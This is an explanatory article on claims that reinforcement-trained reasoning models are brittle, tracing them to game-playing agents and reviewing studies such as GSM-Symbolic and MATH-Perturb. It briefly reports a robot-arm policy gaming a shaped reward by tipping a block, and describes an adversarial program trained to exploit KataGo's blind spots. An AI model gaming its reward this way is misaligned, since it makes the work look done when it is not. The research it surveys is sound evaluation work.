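# Brittleness critiques of reinforcement-trained reasoning models, 2024–2026, and their roots in game-playing AI

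## What did critics say about game-playing agents, and what is a reasoning model?

In artificial intelligence, brittleness is a large loss of performance after a change that should matter little to a system that has learned its task. In the late 2010s, critics said game-playing programs were brittle, at a time when such programs were beating people at Atari games and Go. Between 2024 and 2026, critics said the same of reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. Both kinds of system owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system tries actions, receives a score and shifts towards the actions that score well. Critics tested the game-playing programs by changing the games, for example by moving paddles or drawing new mazes. Later critics tested reasoning models with altered maths problems, larger puzzles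 and long computer tasks, and defenders replied that many of the resulting failures came from the tests.

Some recent objections closely repeat earlier ones about game-playing agents. Two recent objections, that models fail on larger puzzles and that small errors build up, come from older arguments about other kinds of learning. Most game agents began reinforcement learning with no prior knowledge, while a reasoning model begins it after training on an enormous body of human text.

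### Learning Breakout from the score

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The DeepMind system that made deep reinforcement learning famous in 2015 received only the pixels and the score, with no description of the rules. Its policy, the learned rule by which an agent chooses its next action, was a neural network that turned pixels into joystick movements. At first the movements were close to random, but occasionally one put the paddle under the ball, a brick broke and the score rose. The training procedure then changed the network so that similar screens would produce that movement more often. After enough repetitions, the paddle followed the ball.

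Game-playing agents needed a great deal of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) calculated that Rainbow, one of the best Atari learners of the time, needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, before its median score across 57 games reached human level. Most people pick up an Atari game within minutes.

### Small changes to a familiar game

The experiment that critics cited most came from Vicarious, a Californian company that was promoting a rival method. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained A3C, a standard DeepMind algorithm, on ordinary Breakout for 200,000 frames. They then tested it on versions with the same physics but a different layout, without further training. One version raised the paddle by a few pixels, and another put a wall in the middle of the screen. A third had a single group of bricks that moved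 to a new place after each hit, and a fourth had no bricks and three balls to keep in play.

A3C averaged 0.60 points per episode with the raised paddle and 9.55 with the mid-screen wall. Vicarious's own system, the Schema Network, learns explicit rules of cause and effect between objects. It averaged 41.42 and 35.22 on the same two versions, close to its 36.33 on ordinary Breakout. The Schema Network had an advantage because it received a list of objects, while A3C received an image, so Kansky and colleagues also trained A3C with object information added. A3C's score with the raised paddle rose to 11.10, still far below the Schema Network's.

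These results are weaker evidence than their later fame suggests. Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on ordinary Breakout, so nobody can calculate how much its performance fell when the paddle was raised, or tell whether it played well to begin with. The A3C figures average the best two of five training runs, and the standard deviation around that 0.60 was 20 points. Only the raised paddle is a small change in the everyday sense, and Kansky and colleagues acknowledge that the variants require different policies for a high score. With a wall in the way, for example, a player must aim around it, which ordinary Breakout never requires.

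Another of their tests is harder to dismiss. A3C trained on a version of the game in which bricks of some colours earned a point and bricks of others lost one, with the two kinds mixed together. Once its performance levelled off, it was tested on a wall with the good bricks in one half and the bad bricks in the other. A player who had learned what the colours meant would aim for the good half, but A3C showed no preference.

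The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, used the Breakout results as part of a general case against neural networks. He criticised the caption of a popular video of the DeepMind agent, which said the system had realised that a tunnel through the bricks was the best way to win. Marcus replied that the system had no concept of a tunnel or a wall. He argued that it had learned what to do in particular scenes, and that slightly changing a scene exposed its lack of understanding. He called the mistake of crediting it with more "overattribution", a term from animal psychology.

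Besides games, Marcus cited an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on sixteen systems that answered questions about a paragraph. Adding one irrelevant sentence to the paragraph cut their average accuracy from 75% to 36%. Those systems had learned from labelled examples, without reinforcement learning. So his complaint was about neural networks in general from the start, and critics who blame reinforcement learning in particular for brittleness need evidence that he did not supply.

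### New levels of the same game

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues at Google tested agents on new levels from the generator that had made the training levels. This avoided the objection, raised against tests that alter a game, that the altered game is a different one. The levels were small mazes in which an agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones, with a maximum score of 2.1. Agents trained on ten mazes scored 2.1 on those ten and −0.1 on new ones. The score on new mazes was 1.2 with 100 training mazes, 2.0 with 1,000, and 2.1 with 10,000. The training score was 2.1 in every case, so it could not be used to predict which agents would fail on new mazes.

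Zhang and colleagues then showed that agents could score well by memorisation alone. They randomly flipped the value of each object in each maze, so that there was no general rule to learn, and agents still reached the maximum score on 100 such mazes. Atari researchers often added noise during testing to disrupt memorised routines, for instance by making the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. But the overfitted maze agents still scored well on their training mazes under that noise. Their overfitting showed only when they were tested on new mazes.

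At OpenAI, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured the same effect on a larger scale in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They built CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Agents trained on 100 levels completed 99% of those levels and 67% of new ones. With 1,000 training levels the figures were 98% and 85%, and with 16,000 the gap nearly disappeared, at 98.0% and 97.8%. Among agents trained on 500 levels, those with an older, shallower network completed 71% of new levels, while those with a newer, deeper one completed 80%. In a harder maze game, the gap between training levels and new levels persisted with 16,000 training levels and closed with 128,000.

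The objection therefore depends on how many levels an agent trained on. Game agents failed on new levels when they had trained on too few, and even training sets well into the thousands, far larger than most researchers used at the time, were too small. More varied training fixed this, at least in games whose levels a program can generate without limit. It may have helped less outside such games. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Amy Zhang (2018) found more pronounced overfitting when agents had to work from natural images.

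### An opponent that searches for the losing position

A program that performs well on average can still fail badly in some situations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such failures in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, without changing the rules of the game. KataGo learned by playing against itself, which in theory exposes a program to opponents that exploit each of its weaknesses. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This program could feed positions to KataGo's network and see the output, which it used to predict KataGo's replies.

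Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, by getting it to pass too early. This attack depended on the scoring rules for computer Go, and a hand-written restriction on passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the protected version. The new attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% until a move or so before the capture. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than it needs to outplay any human, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

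The same attacker loses to human amateurs. It plays bad Go that leads to positions KataGo evaluates incorrectly. One member of the team, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help, including one game in which the bot started with nine free stones.

KataGo's failure is the hardest of the game-era results to blame on the test conditions. KataGo played on the board and under the rules it had trained on, and the attacker could only place stones or pass. The 97% figure does not measure how often KataGo fails in ordinary play. The program had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

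More training helped less here than it had in CoinRun. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games in the middle of a ring attack, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. After further training of its own, the attacker won 47% of 400 games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that a new ring attack still won 56% of games against a version from May 2024, even when that version examined 65,536 positions per move. Practice on one form of the attack had made the weakness harder to exploit but had not removed the underlying misjudgement.

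### Long tasks and rare rewards

The objections so far concern what a finished agent does. Irpan questioned whether training would produce a working agent at all, and much of the difficulty came from the reward. A sparse reward arrives only when the agent reaches the goal, so the agent learns nothing until it gets there by luck, which is less likely in longer tasks.

A shaped reward gives partial credit for progress toward a goal, which speeds up learning but can let a policy earn credit without completing the task. Irpan describes a robot arm that was supposed to lift a red block and stack it on a blue one, and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The policy learned to tip the block over, which raises the bottom face without lifting the block.

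Irpan pointed to published results on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, trained with a sparser reward than usual. Across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, the lower quartile of reward was close to zero. Irpan took this to mean that about a quarter of runs failed by chance alone. The result is better evidence that training was unstable than that long tasks were out of reach, because HalfCheetah only has to run. Three in ten runs also failed in Irpan's own trials on a much easier problem, balancing a pendulum with generous partial credit. Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new algorithms had tackled most of the problems on Irpan's list, and that agents could now cope with settings they had not seen in training.

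### Two charges with other ancestors

The claim that reasoning models fail once a puzzle grows beyond a certain size resembles the Breakout result, but it comes from a debate about language and rules that is older than deep reinforcement learning. People who understand how to add two numbers can add longer ones, and people who can follow a sentence with one clause inside another can usually follow a new sentence with the same structure. Cognitive scientists call this systematic generalisation. Marcus conjectured in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that the simple recurrent networks of the time would have trouble extending such structure to unfamiliar sentences.

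The conjecture rested on a distinction between interpolation, which fills in between known examples, and extrapolation, which goes beyond them. Marcus held that neural networks interpolate well but extrapolate poorly. In 2018 he cited new support from Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, whose recurrent networks handled test items close to the training items but failed badly when they had to combine known parts in new ways. When researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that reasoning models broke down on larger puzzles, Marcus's *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* placed the result in a line of work going back to his own in 1998.

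CoinRun provides no evidence for or against this criticism. Its test levels come from the same distribution as its training levels, so an agent could complete all of them by interpolation.

The other criticism with separate roots is compounding error: the more steps a task has, the lower the chance of completing it, because each step can go wrong. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analysed this problem in systems that learn by copying an expert. Such a system is trained on situations the expert encountered, but once it runs by itself, its own actions determine which situations come next.

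Suppose that the copy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and that the task has T steps. Over the whole task the expected number of first slips is at most Tε. A slip can carry the copy somewhere the expert never went, where its training offers no guidance, and in the worst case it then errs at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying the two gives the bound. If J is the expected total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1, then

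J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

Doubling the length of a task can quadruple the damage from mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes an example in which each prediction in a sequence takes the previous one as its input. With an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, the paper's formula gives about 9.4 expected mistakes, compared with 0.5 if no mistake led to others.

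As a remedy, they also proposed letting the copy act, recording the situations it gets into, asking the expert what to do in each, adding the answers to the training data and training again. The expected damage then grows in proportion to T, if the expert can recover quickly from the copy's mistakes. In a kart-racing game, a driver that learned only from an expert's laps kept falling off the track however many laps it studied, because the expert never demonstrated how to get back from the edge. A driver trained with the new procedure no longer fell off after fifteen rounds.

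Reinforcement learning already includes this remedy, because the agent learns from situations that its own actions produce. The quadratic bound therefore applies more naturally to a language model trained only to imitate text than to one that has since been trained on its own attempts. Later writers on language models often make a different argument, in which they leave out the change of situation and multiply the success rates of the separate steps.

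### How a reasoning model is made

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary language model. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast quantity of text. To predict well, it has to learn much of what the text contains, including facts, computer code and worked solutions to maths problems. Developers usually then train it more briefly on example answers.

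Reinforcement learning comes next, on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a coding exercise with a set of tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem. Each attempt consists of thinking tokens, which are the working that precedes the final answer, and then the answer. The program marks the answer right or wrong. In a common version of the method, training then makes the tokens in better-than-average attempts more probable and the tokens in the others less probable. Often the working itself isn't marked, so a line of reasoning becomes more probable because it tended to end in a correct answer. OpenAI released the first widely used model of this type, o1, in September 2024, and other developers soon followed.

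Training a reasoning model has all the parts of the Atari set-up. The model is the policy, the text so far takes the place of the screen, and each new token is an action. The reward is about as sparse as possible, with one mark after what may be thousands of tokens. By Irpan's reasoning this should fail, and from a random start it would, because random tokens almost never form a correct solution. But a pretrained model can already solve some problems. If it solves a problem once in sixteen tries on average, a batch of sixteen attempts has about a 64% chance of containing at least one success that training can reinforce. If it never solves the problem, the reward provides nothing to learn from. Irpan had listed this approach among the plausible futures for the field, with a faster method for learning the basics and reinforcement learning for fine-tuning. He pointed to the first AlphaGo, which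 learned from examples before reinforcement learning and so is one exception to the pattern of game agents starting from nothing.

*Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, compared the usual approach to reinforcement learning with learning a board game from a friend who lists the legal moves but never mentions the aim. A reasoning model is more like a player who has read every book on the game, because it is pretrained on text before reinforcement training begins. This makes the old experiments less directly applicable to reasoning models. The game-playing agent A3C had never encountered a wall in the middle of the screen, whereas a language model has processed many variations on most school maths problems before its first reward. Whether reinforcement training then broadens or narrows what the model gained from pretraining is a separate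 empirical question.

The same reading creates a difficulty that the game researchers could avoid. Test problems, or close copies of them, may be in a model's training data, which is called contamination. The closest parallel in games is the maze agents that had memorised ten levels. Researchers could generate a maze that was certainly new to those agents by changing the random seed. Nobody can be confident that a maths problem is new to a model if it has been on the internet for years. This is largely why critics of reasoning models alter well-known problems. If accuracy drops when only the names and numbers change, memorisation is a plausible explanation.

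### What a fair test of brittleness needs

A drop in the score is evidence of brittleness only if the altered task is no harder than the original. The mid-screen wall makes the task harder because it requires aiming. Replacing 12 with 4,807 in a word problem is a subtler case. The method stays the same but the calculation gets longer, so a system that fully understands the problem could still make more mistakes.

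The altered problem must also be valid, meaning that the test-taker can reach a correct answer and the marking accepts it. CoinRun shows how a designer can check this. Agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels completed 98% of new ones, so impossible levels cannot explain why agents trained on 100 levels completed only 67%. Without such a check, a low score may be an evaluation artifact, which is a failure caused by the test's design or scoring rather than by a lack of the ability being tested.

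The reliability of a score also depends on the number of trials. If a model answers 80% of 50 problems correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so a fall to 72% on an altered set of the same size could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 trials, the margin is under one point. Cobbe and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each measurement and repeated the whole experiment with five separately generated training sets, because two reinforcement learning runs can produce different results even when only the random seed differs. Wang and colleagues measured their attacker's 97.3% win rate over 1,000 games. They could play only 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, so the attacker's 72% win rate in those games has a margin of about 12 points.

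## Do reasoning models fail when numbers or irrelevant details in a maths problem change?

The best-known test of whether language models depend on the familiar details of a problem is *GSM-Symbolic*, published by Apple researchers in October 2024. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) changed the names and numbers in school maths questions, or added an irrelevant remark, and gave the questions to 25 language models. They concluded that the models were imitating solutions from their training data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning. Only two of the models, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, were reasoning models.

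The approach resembles the altered Breakout games, although new numbers are a milder change than a wall across the screen. Each change was meant to be a simple perturbation, which leaves the original solution method valid, rather than a hard one, in which a small change in wording makes that method wrong.

### From one question to fifty

The questions came from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. It has been public since 2021, so many models may have trained on it. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of its test questions into templates. They replaced the names and numbers with variables, gave each variable a range of values, and added conditions to keep the answer sensible, such as requiring a whole number. A program then filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 sets of 100 questions. Each set contains one version of every original, so a model's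 score on it can be compared with its score on the originals.

One template comes from a question about a child's toys. There are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. The number of balls is therefore 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. The template replaces the numbers with x, y, z and total, so the answer is always total − (x + y + z). If the program draws 45, 27, 36 and 240, the same three operations give 132 balls.

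The team checked ten versions of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. Before each question, the model received eight worked examples and an instruction to think step by step.

### The failures Apple reported

Scores varied from one set to the next. Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and the gap for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini was about 15 points. Scores also tended to fall when the numbers changed. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was high relative to the 50 variant scores. Microsoft's Phi-2 fell from 53% to 41.4%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 94.9%. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation.

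Accuracy fell most when questions included distractor clauses, which are added statements that should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The distractor is that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185. Phi-3-mini, another small Microsoft model, fell furthest, from 85% on the original questions to 18% with distractors. Some models did no better when shown eight correct solutions to the same question with different numbers, though others improved a good deal.

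Harder versions of the questions added clauses needed to solve them. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The harder versions add a third rate after 25 minutes, and then a discount on large bills. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two reasoning models and for GPT-4o, the strongest of the others.

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | One more needed clause | Two more needed clauses | Distractor clause |
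|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New numbers made little difference to either reasoning model. o1-mini did slightly better on the variants than on the originals. o1-preview lost 3.3 points, which is within the margin of error of about 4 points for a score of 96 out of 100. The study's results for reasoning models therefore provide almost no support for the general claim that models do worse when the numbers change.

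Adding an irrelevant detail lowered the reasoning models' accuracy. Compared with the same kind of question without the detail, o1-mini lost 28.5 points and o1-preview lost 15.3. GPT-4o lost 31.8, so the reasoning models were, if anything, harder to distract. Length alone does not explain the losses, because o1-preview coped with two extra relevant clauses but did worse when a single irrelevant one was added.

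### How much of the variation is chance?

The first detailed reply was ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), by Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov. They argued that scores should vary across sets even if nothing is wrong with a model's reasoning. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability p. The number of correct answers in a set of 100 then has variance

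100 × p × (1 − p).

Gemma2-9B averaged 79.1% on the variants. At that average, the standard deviation expected from chance is about 4.1 points, and the observed figure was 3.0. Fifty random draws with a standard deviation of 3 typically span about 13 points, so a gap of just over 12 between the best and worst sets is unremarkable.

The observed spread is smaller than the formula predicts because questions differ in difficulty. A model gets some templates right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, and neither kind adds much variation between sets.

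Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that a solver that truly understands a question should get it right every time the names change, so any variation counts against the model. They acknowledged that people vary too, but thought the variation tiny on sums this simple. By their standard, a model that sets up every problem correctly but occasionally forgets to carry a one has failed to reason. The disagreement is partly about what "reasoning" should mean, and more test scores would not resolve it.

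To test whether average scores had fallen, Apple's team used a t-test that compared the 50 variant scores with the original score as if the original score were exact. Phi-3-mini, for example, averaged 80.7% on the variants, and an average over 50 sets is precise to within about a point. Its 85% on the original questions comes from only 100 answers and has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the 4.3-point fall could easily be luck. In the later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that the falls are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but maintained that their own assumptions suited the question better.

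### Were the new questions harder?

The toy template also cannot produce the question it came from. The original had 62 toys and 14 balls, but the template's range starts at 100 for the total and 85 for the balls. Its versions therefore need longer sums.

The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated how much larger numbers reduce accuracy. It measured how often two small models made addition errors as the numbers grew and the sums needed more carrying, then calculated each model's chance of getting all three operations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 82.1% with Apple's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original values. This 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points the model lost across the whole benchmark. For Llama3-8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates cover one template out of a hundred, so they show that larger numbers could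 have lowered the benchmark scores, but not by how much.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the numbers stayed within a range the models could handle. They extracted the calculations from the answers of a version of Gemma2-9B and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. Over a problem with three or four steps, that gap lowers accuracy by roughly two points. The model's accuracy had fallen by about eight, so by Apple's own figures arithmetic errors explain part of the drop but not most of it.

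Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the original 25 models, this time with a method designed for answers that are grouped by problem. The fifty versions of the toy problem are not independent evidence, because a model will get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong depending on whether it can identify what to subtract. The 5,000 answers are therefore evidence about 100 problems, and treating them as 5,000 separate problems will make chance differences look real.

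A mixed-effects model deals with this by giving every template its own level of difficulty. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the equation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × variant + u(template).

Here "variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, u adjusts for the template's difficulty, and b is the effect of using a new version of the same problem instead of the original. To estimate the uncertainty in b, the researchers refitted the equation 2,000 times, each time on a random selection of whole templates.

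Eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant fall. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 tests would produce about one significant result by chance, on average, even if nothing had changed. After a standard correction for this, only Phi-2's fall, from 60% to 39.7%, remained significant.

A result that is not statistically significant can still be real, particularly with only 100 original questions. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7.1 points and still missed the significance threshold. All but one of the 20 models scored lower on the variants. This may reflect a pattern, but the models all answered the same questions, so if the variants happened to be harder, every model would be affected.

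The variants did contain larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues scored each question by summing the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, which roughly counts their digits. The original toy problem scores 5.1 and the version with 240 toys scores 7.0. When they added this measure to the equation, the fall was no longer significant for four of the eight models. The remaining falls may have several causes, since the measure ignores fractions and the difficulty of particular operations.

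They also asked the models to write a short program for each problem and let the computer do the arithmetic. Phi-2, whose score had fallen the most in the study, then scored 63% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. It could evidently set up the variants about as well as the originals, but struggled with the arithmetic. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation except learned patterns, the explanation Apple's team had proposed for all the models.

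The rerun also casts doubt on some of the original figures. In Apple's results, the basic version of Google's Gemma-7B fell from 50% to 25.6%, but in the rerun it went from 48% to 47.7%. Apple's table lists identical variant scores for that model and a differently trained version of it, which suggests a mistake. Differences in model versions or prompts may explain other mismatches.

None of the 20 models was a reasoning model. All were open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and Długosz and colleagues left out all of OpenAI's models, including both o1 models. Their work weakens the original evidence about small models from 2024, but the only GSM-Symbolic results for reasoning models in this dispute are still the two rows in Apple's table.

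### Which details are really irrelevant?

This statistical criticism does not apply to the distractor result, which Długosz and colleagues did not examine. The losses of 15 to 30 points are far too large to be due to chance. A more serious doubt is whether the added clauses were in fact irrelevant.

Apple's published examples vary in how clearly the added detail is irrelevant. The kiwi question has one correct answer, because smaller kiwis still count toward the total. In another example, a shopper buys supplies that come to $291, and the task is to find what the shopper pays now, "assuming that" prices were 10% cheaper last year. o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is clearly wrong, although the wording suggests that last year's prices should be used. In a third, the task is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected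 answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39, though people who attach a condition to a question usually mean it to affect the answer.

A replication in March 2026 tried to separate the misleading clauses from the ambiguous ones. Apple had not released its distractor questions, so the replicators asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, and 945 of the results were usable. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the full set of clauses, accuracy fell about as much as Apple had reported.

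Next, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sorted the 945 clauses into truly irrelevant, ambiguous and relevant. It classified only 117 as truly irrelevant. In one of these, a worker had taken unpaid days off in a month the question did not ask about. In one of the rejected clauses, three of a basketball player's three-point baskets had later been confirmed as two-pointers, which would change the player's total. On the 117 questions that passed, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero.

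GPT-4o's result is the most informative of the three. It lost 32 points in Apple's test but none in the replication, which used a version from the same period. Progress since 2024 therefore cannot explain the difference, so it must have come from the content of the clauses.

The replication has several weaknesses. A model wrote the clauses, and they may not resemble Apple's. With 117 questions, a model that gets about 95% right has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the test could miss a small effect, though not one of 15 points. Claude Opus 4.6 did the sorting, and the two auditors agreed poorly. One kept 12% of the clauses and the other 36%, and their agreement score was 0.32, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The losses were indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection, which makes the finding less dependent on how strictly the clauses were sorted.

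The audit was meant to drop any clause that a reasonable solver might use in the calculation. That removes unfair questions, but it may also remove fair questions with a tempting wrong answer, which are the ones Apple's team wanted to ask. A test whose added remarks are all obviously irrelevant would be too easy. The replication shows that models can ignore clearly irrelevant remarks, but it doesn't show how they handle a clause like the one about the small kiwis.

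*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) offers some evidence on that point. Its distractors had to leave the correct answer unchanged without being trivial to ignore, and the researchers checked a random sample by hand. They also wrote filler clauses that reused the same number in a descriptive remark irrelevant to the calculation. When the models wrote out their working, the distractors lowered scores by around ten points and the filler by 5.2. Filler without a number had no detectable effect. Some of the loss therefore came merely from having an unused number in the question, and ambiguity is a poor explanation for that part. Still, the loss from the distractors was well below the drops for o1-mini and GPT-4o in Apple's test.

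The effect extends beyond English and the models of 2024. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added details containing one number each to school maths problems in Bangla. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 both became less accurate as more details were added. The details were meant to relate to the story without affecting the answer, a description that also fits many of the clauses the 2026 audit rejected.

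### New numbers and new wording for newer models

*GeoLaux* (Fu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of how reasoning models handle changed numbers. It collects geometry problems from recent Chinese high-school entrance exams. To check whether models had memorised the problems, the researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to change the numbers in 159 of the shorter ones, and people verified the changes. In one problem, a length of 5 became 10 and the answer changed from 3 + √2 to 6 + 2√2.

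Three of the five models tested were reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 went from 94.5% to 95.2% on problems of up to four steps, and from 94.7% to 94.2% on problems of five to eight steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 97.6% on the first group and lost one point on the second. Claude 4.5 Thinking lost 4.3 points on the first group and 2.5 on the second, which amounts to a handful of problems.

Fu and colleagues also counted how often a model answered an altered problem with the original's answer, a direct sign of memorisation. No model did so more than 2.5% of the time. The problems came from exams of the previous two years, so they may never have been in the models' training data. The result is therefore good evidence that these models can apply a method to new numbers, but weaker evidence about their performance on old, widely copied problems such as those in GSM8K.

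*MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) changed the wording of problems but kept the numbers, so longer sums can't explain any drop in scores. It used 130 fairly difficult problems, half from the standard MATH benchmark and half from past competitions, with four rewordings of each. Among the 34 models tested, the scores of the strongest hardly changed. OpenAI's GPT-5 went from 97.7% to 96.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 96.1% to 96.4%. Two Claude models each lost 3.3 points, from scores of around 75%. The largest drop, 11.5 points, was in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Another model of that size lost 9.6 points, but it had learned to write out its working by imitating a larger reasoning model, so its drop is weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

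With 130 original problems, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the Claude results could be due to chance. The drops of 11.5 and 9.6 points are less likely to be due to chance.

Some rewordings may also have changed the problem. In an original that Kirtane and colleagues print, one dog walker has 16 dogs and another has 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if the first took on 4x more dogs or if x of the second's dogs moved to the first, and the answer is 5. In the reworded version, Alice owns 16 first editions and Bob owns 12 signed copies, and the question concerns the ratio of first editions to signed copies. But if Bob gives Alice some signed copies, Alice still has 16 first editions. Read literally, the equation becomes

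(16 + 4y) / 12 = 16 / (12 − y),

and the answer is 8, although the marking accepts only 5. Such flaws cannot be common enough to trouble a strong solver much, since GPT-5 gave the expected answer to nearly 97% of the rewordings. A weaker model may be less good at guessing what the question was supposed to say.

Kirtane and colleagues also ran GSM-Symbolic on 21 newer open models, and 19 of them scored lower on the variants. However, they compared the variants with the whole GSM8K test set, not with the 100 original questions the variants were made from. For Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model that can reason before answering, the gap was 2.4 points. The choice of questions alone can produce a gap of about that size. For example, o1-mini scored 95.1% on the full test set and 93.0% on those 100 originals.

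### What is left of the charge

The evidence no longer supports the claim that strong reasoning models lose much accuracy when the numbers in a school maths problem change. That evidence was already weak for o1-mini in 2024, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as accurate on altered geometry problems as on the originals. Rewording still seems to lower the accuracy of some small models, by around ten points in the worst cases, but for the strongest models any effect is within the margin of error.

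The evidence that irrelevant details cause wrong answers is stronger, but much narrower than Apple's headline figure suggests. Models often use a detail because it is in the question, and the audit indicates that many of the details behind the large drops could reasonably be taken as relevant. Using details this way can still cause wrong answers in ordinary use, where people mention things that turn out not to matter. It is uncertain whether the best current models are also misled by clauses that are tempting but clearly irrelevant. To find out, researchers would need several hundred such clauses, and human readers would have to agree on the correct answer to each question before any model attempted it.

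## Do they fail when the familiar method no longer works or the text is scrambled?

Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't change how to solve it, so a model that has learned the method can pass by applying it automatically. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on hard perturbations, which are small edits that make the learned method fail, and used simple perturbations as a comparison.

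### One function, three denominators

One of their original problems asks for the range of a function, meaning all the values that y can take:

y = (x² + 3x + 2) / (x + 1).

The numerator factors into (x + 1)(x + 2), so x + 1 cancels and leaves the straight line y = x + 2 with one point missing. Since x cannot be −1, y takes every value except 1. The simple perturbation changes the denominator to x + 2. The same cancellation leaves y = x + 1, and y takes every value except −1. (The paper's illustration prints −1 and −2 as the excluded values, but those are the excluded values of x.)

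The hard perturbation changes the denominator to x. Now nothing cancels, and the function becomes

y = x + 3 + 2/x.

For positive x, the sum x + 2/x is at least 2√2, and for negative x it is at most −2√2. So y cannot fall between 3 − 2√2 and 3 + 2√2 (roughly 0.17 and 5.83). GPT-4o still followed the old routine. It simplified the expression, noted that y goes to infinity in both directions, and answered that y can be anything except zero.

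Twelve PhD students wrote a simple and a hard version of each of 279 problems from level 5, the hardest level of MATH, a standard collection of American high-school competition problems. Each edit had to be as small as possible and change the answer. A second annotator checked every new problem, and the team reviewed those where o1-mini's answer differed from the expected one. The models were not allowed to run code, because a brute-force search solves many of the problems.

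The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the three reasoning models and two of the other fifteen models, with the date of the version tested.

| Model | Original | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (December 2024) | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
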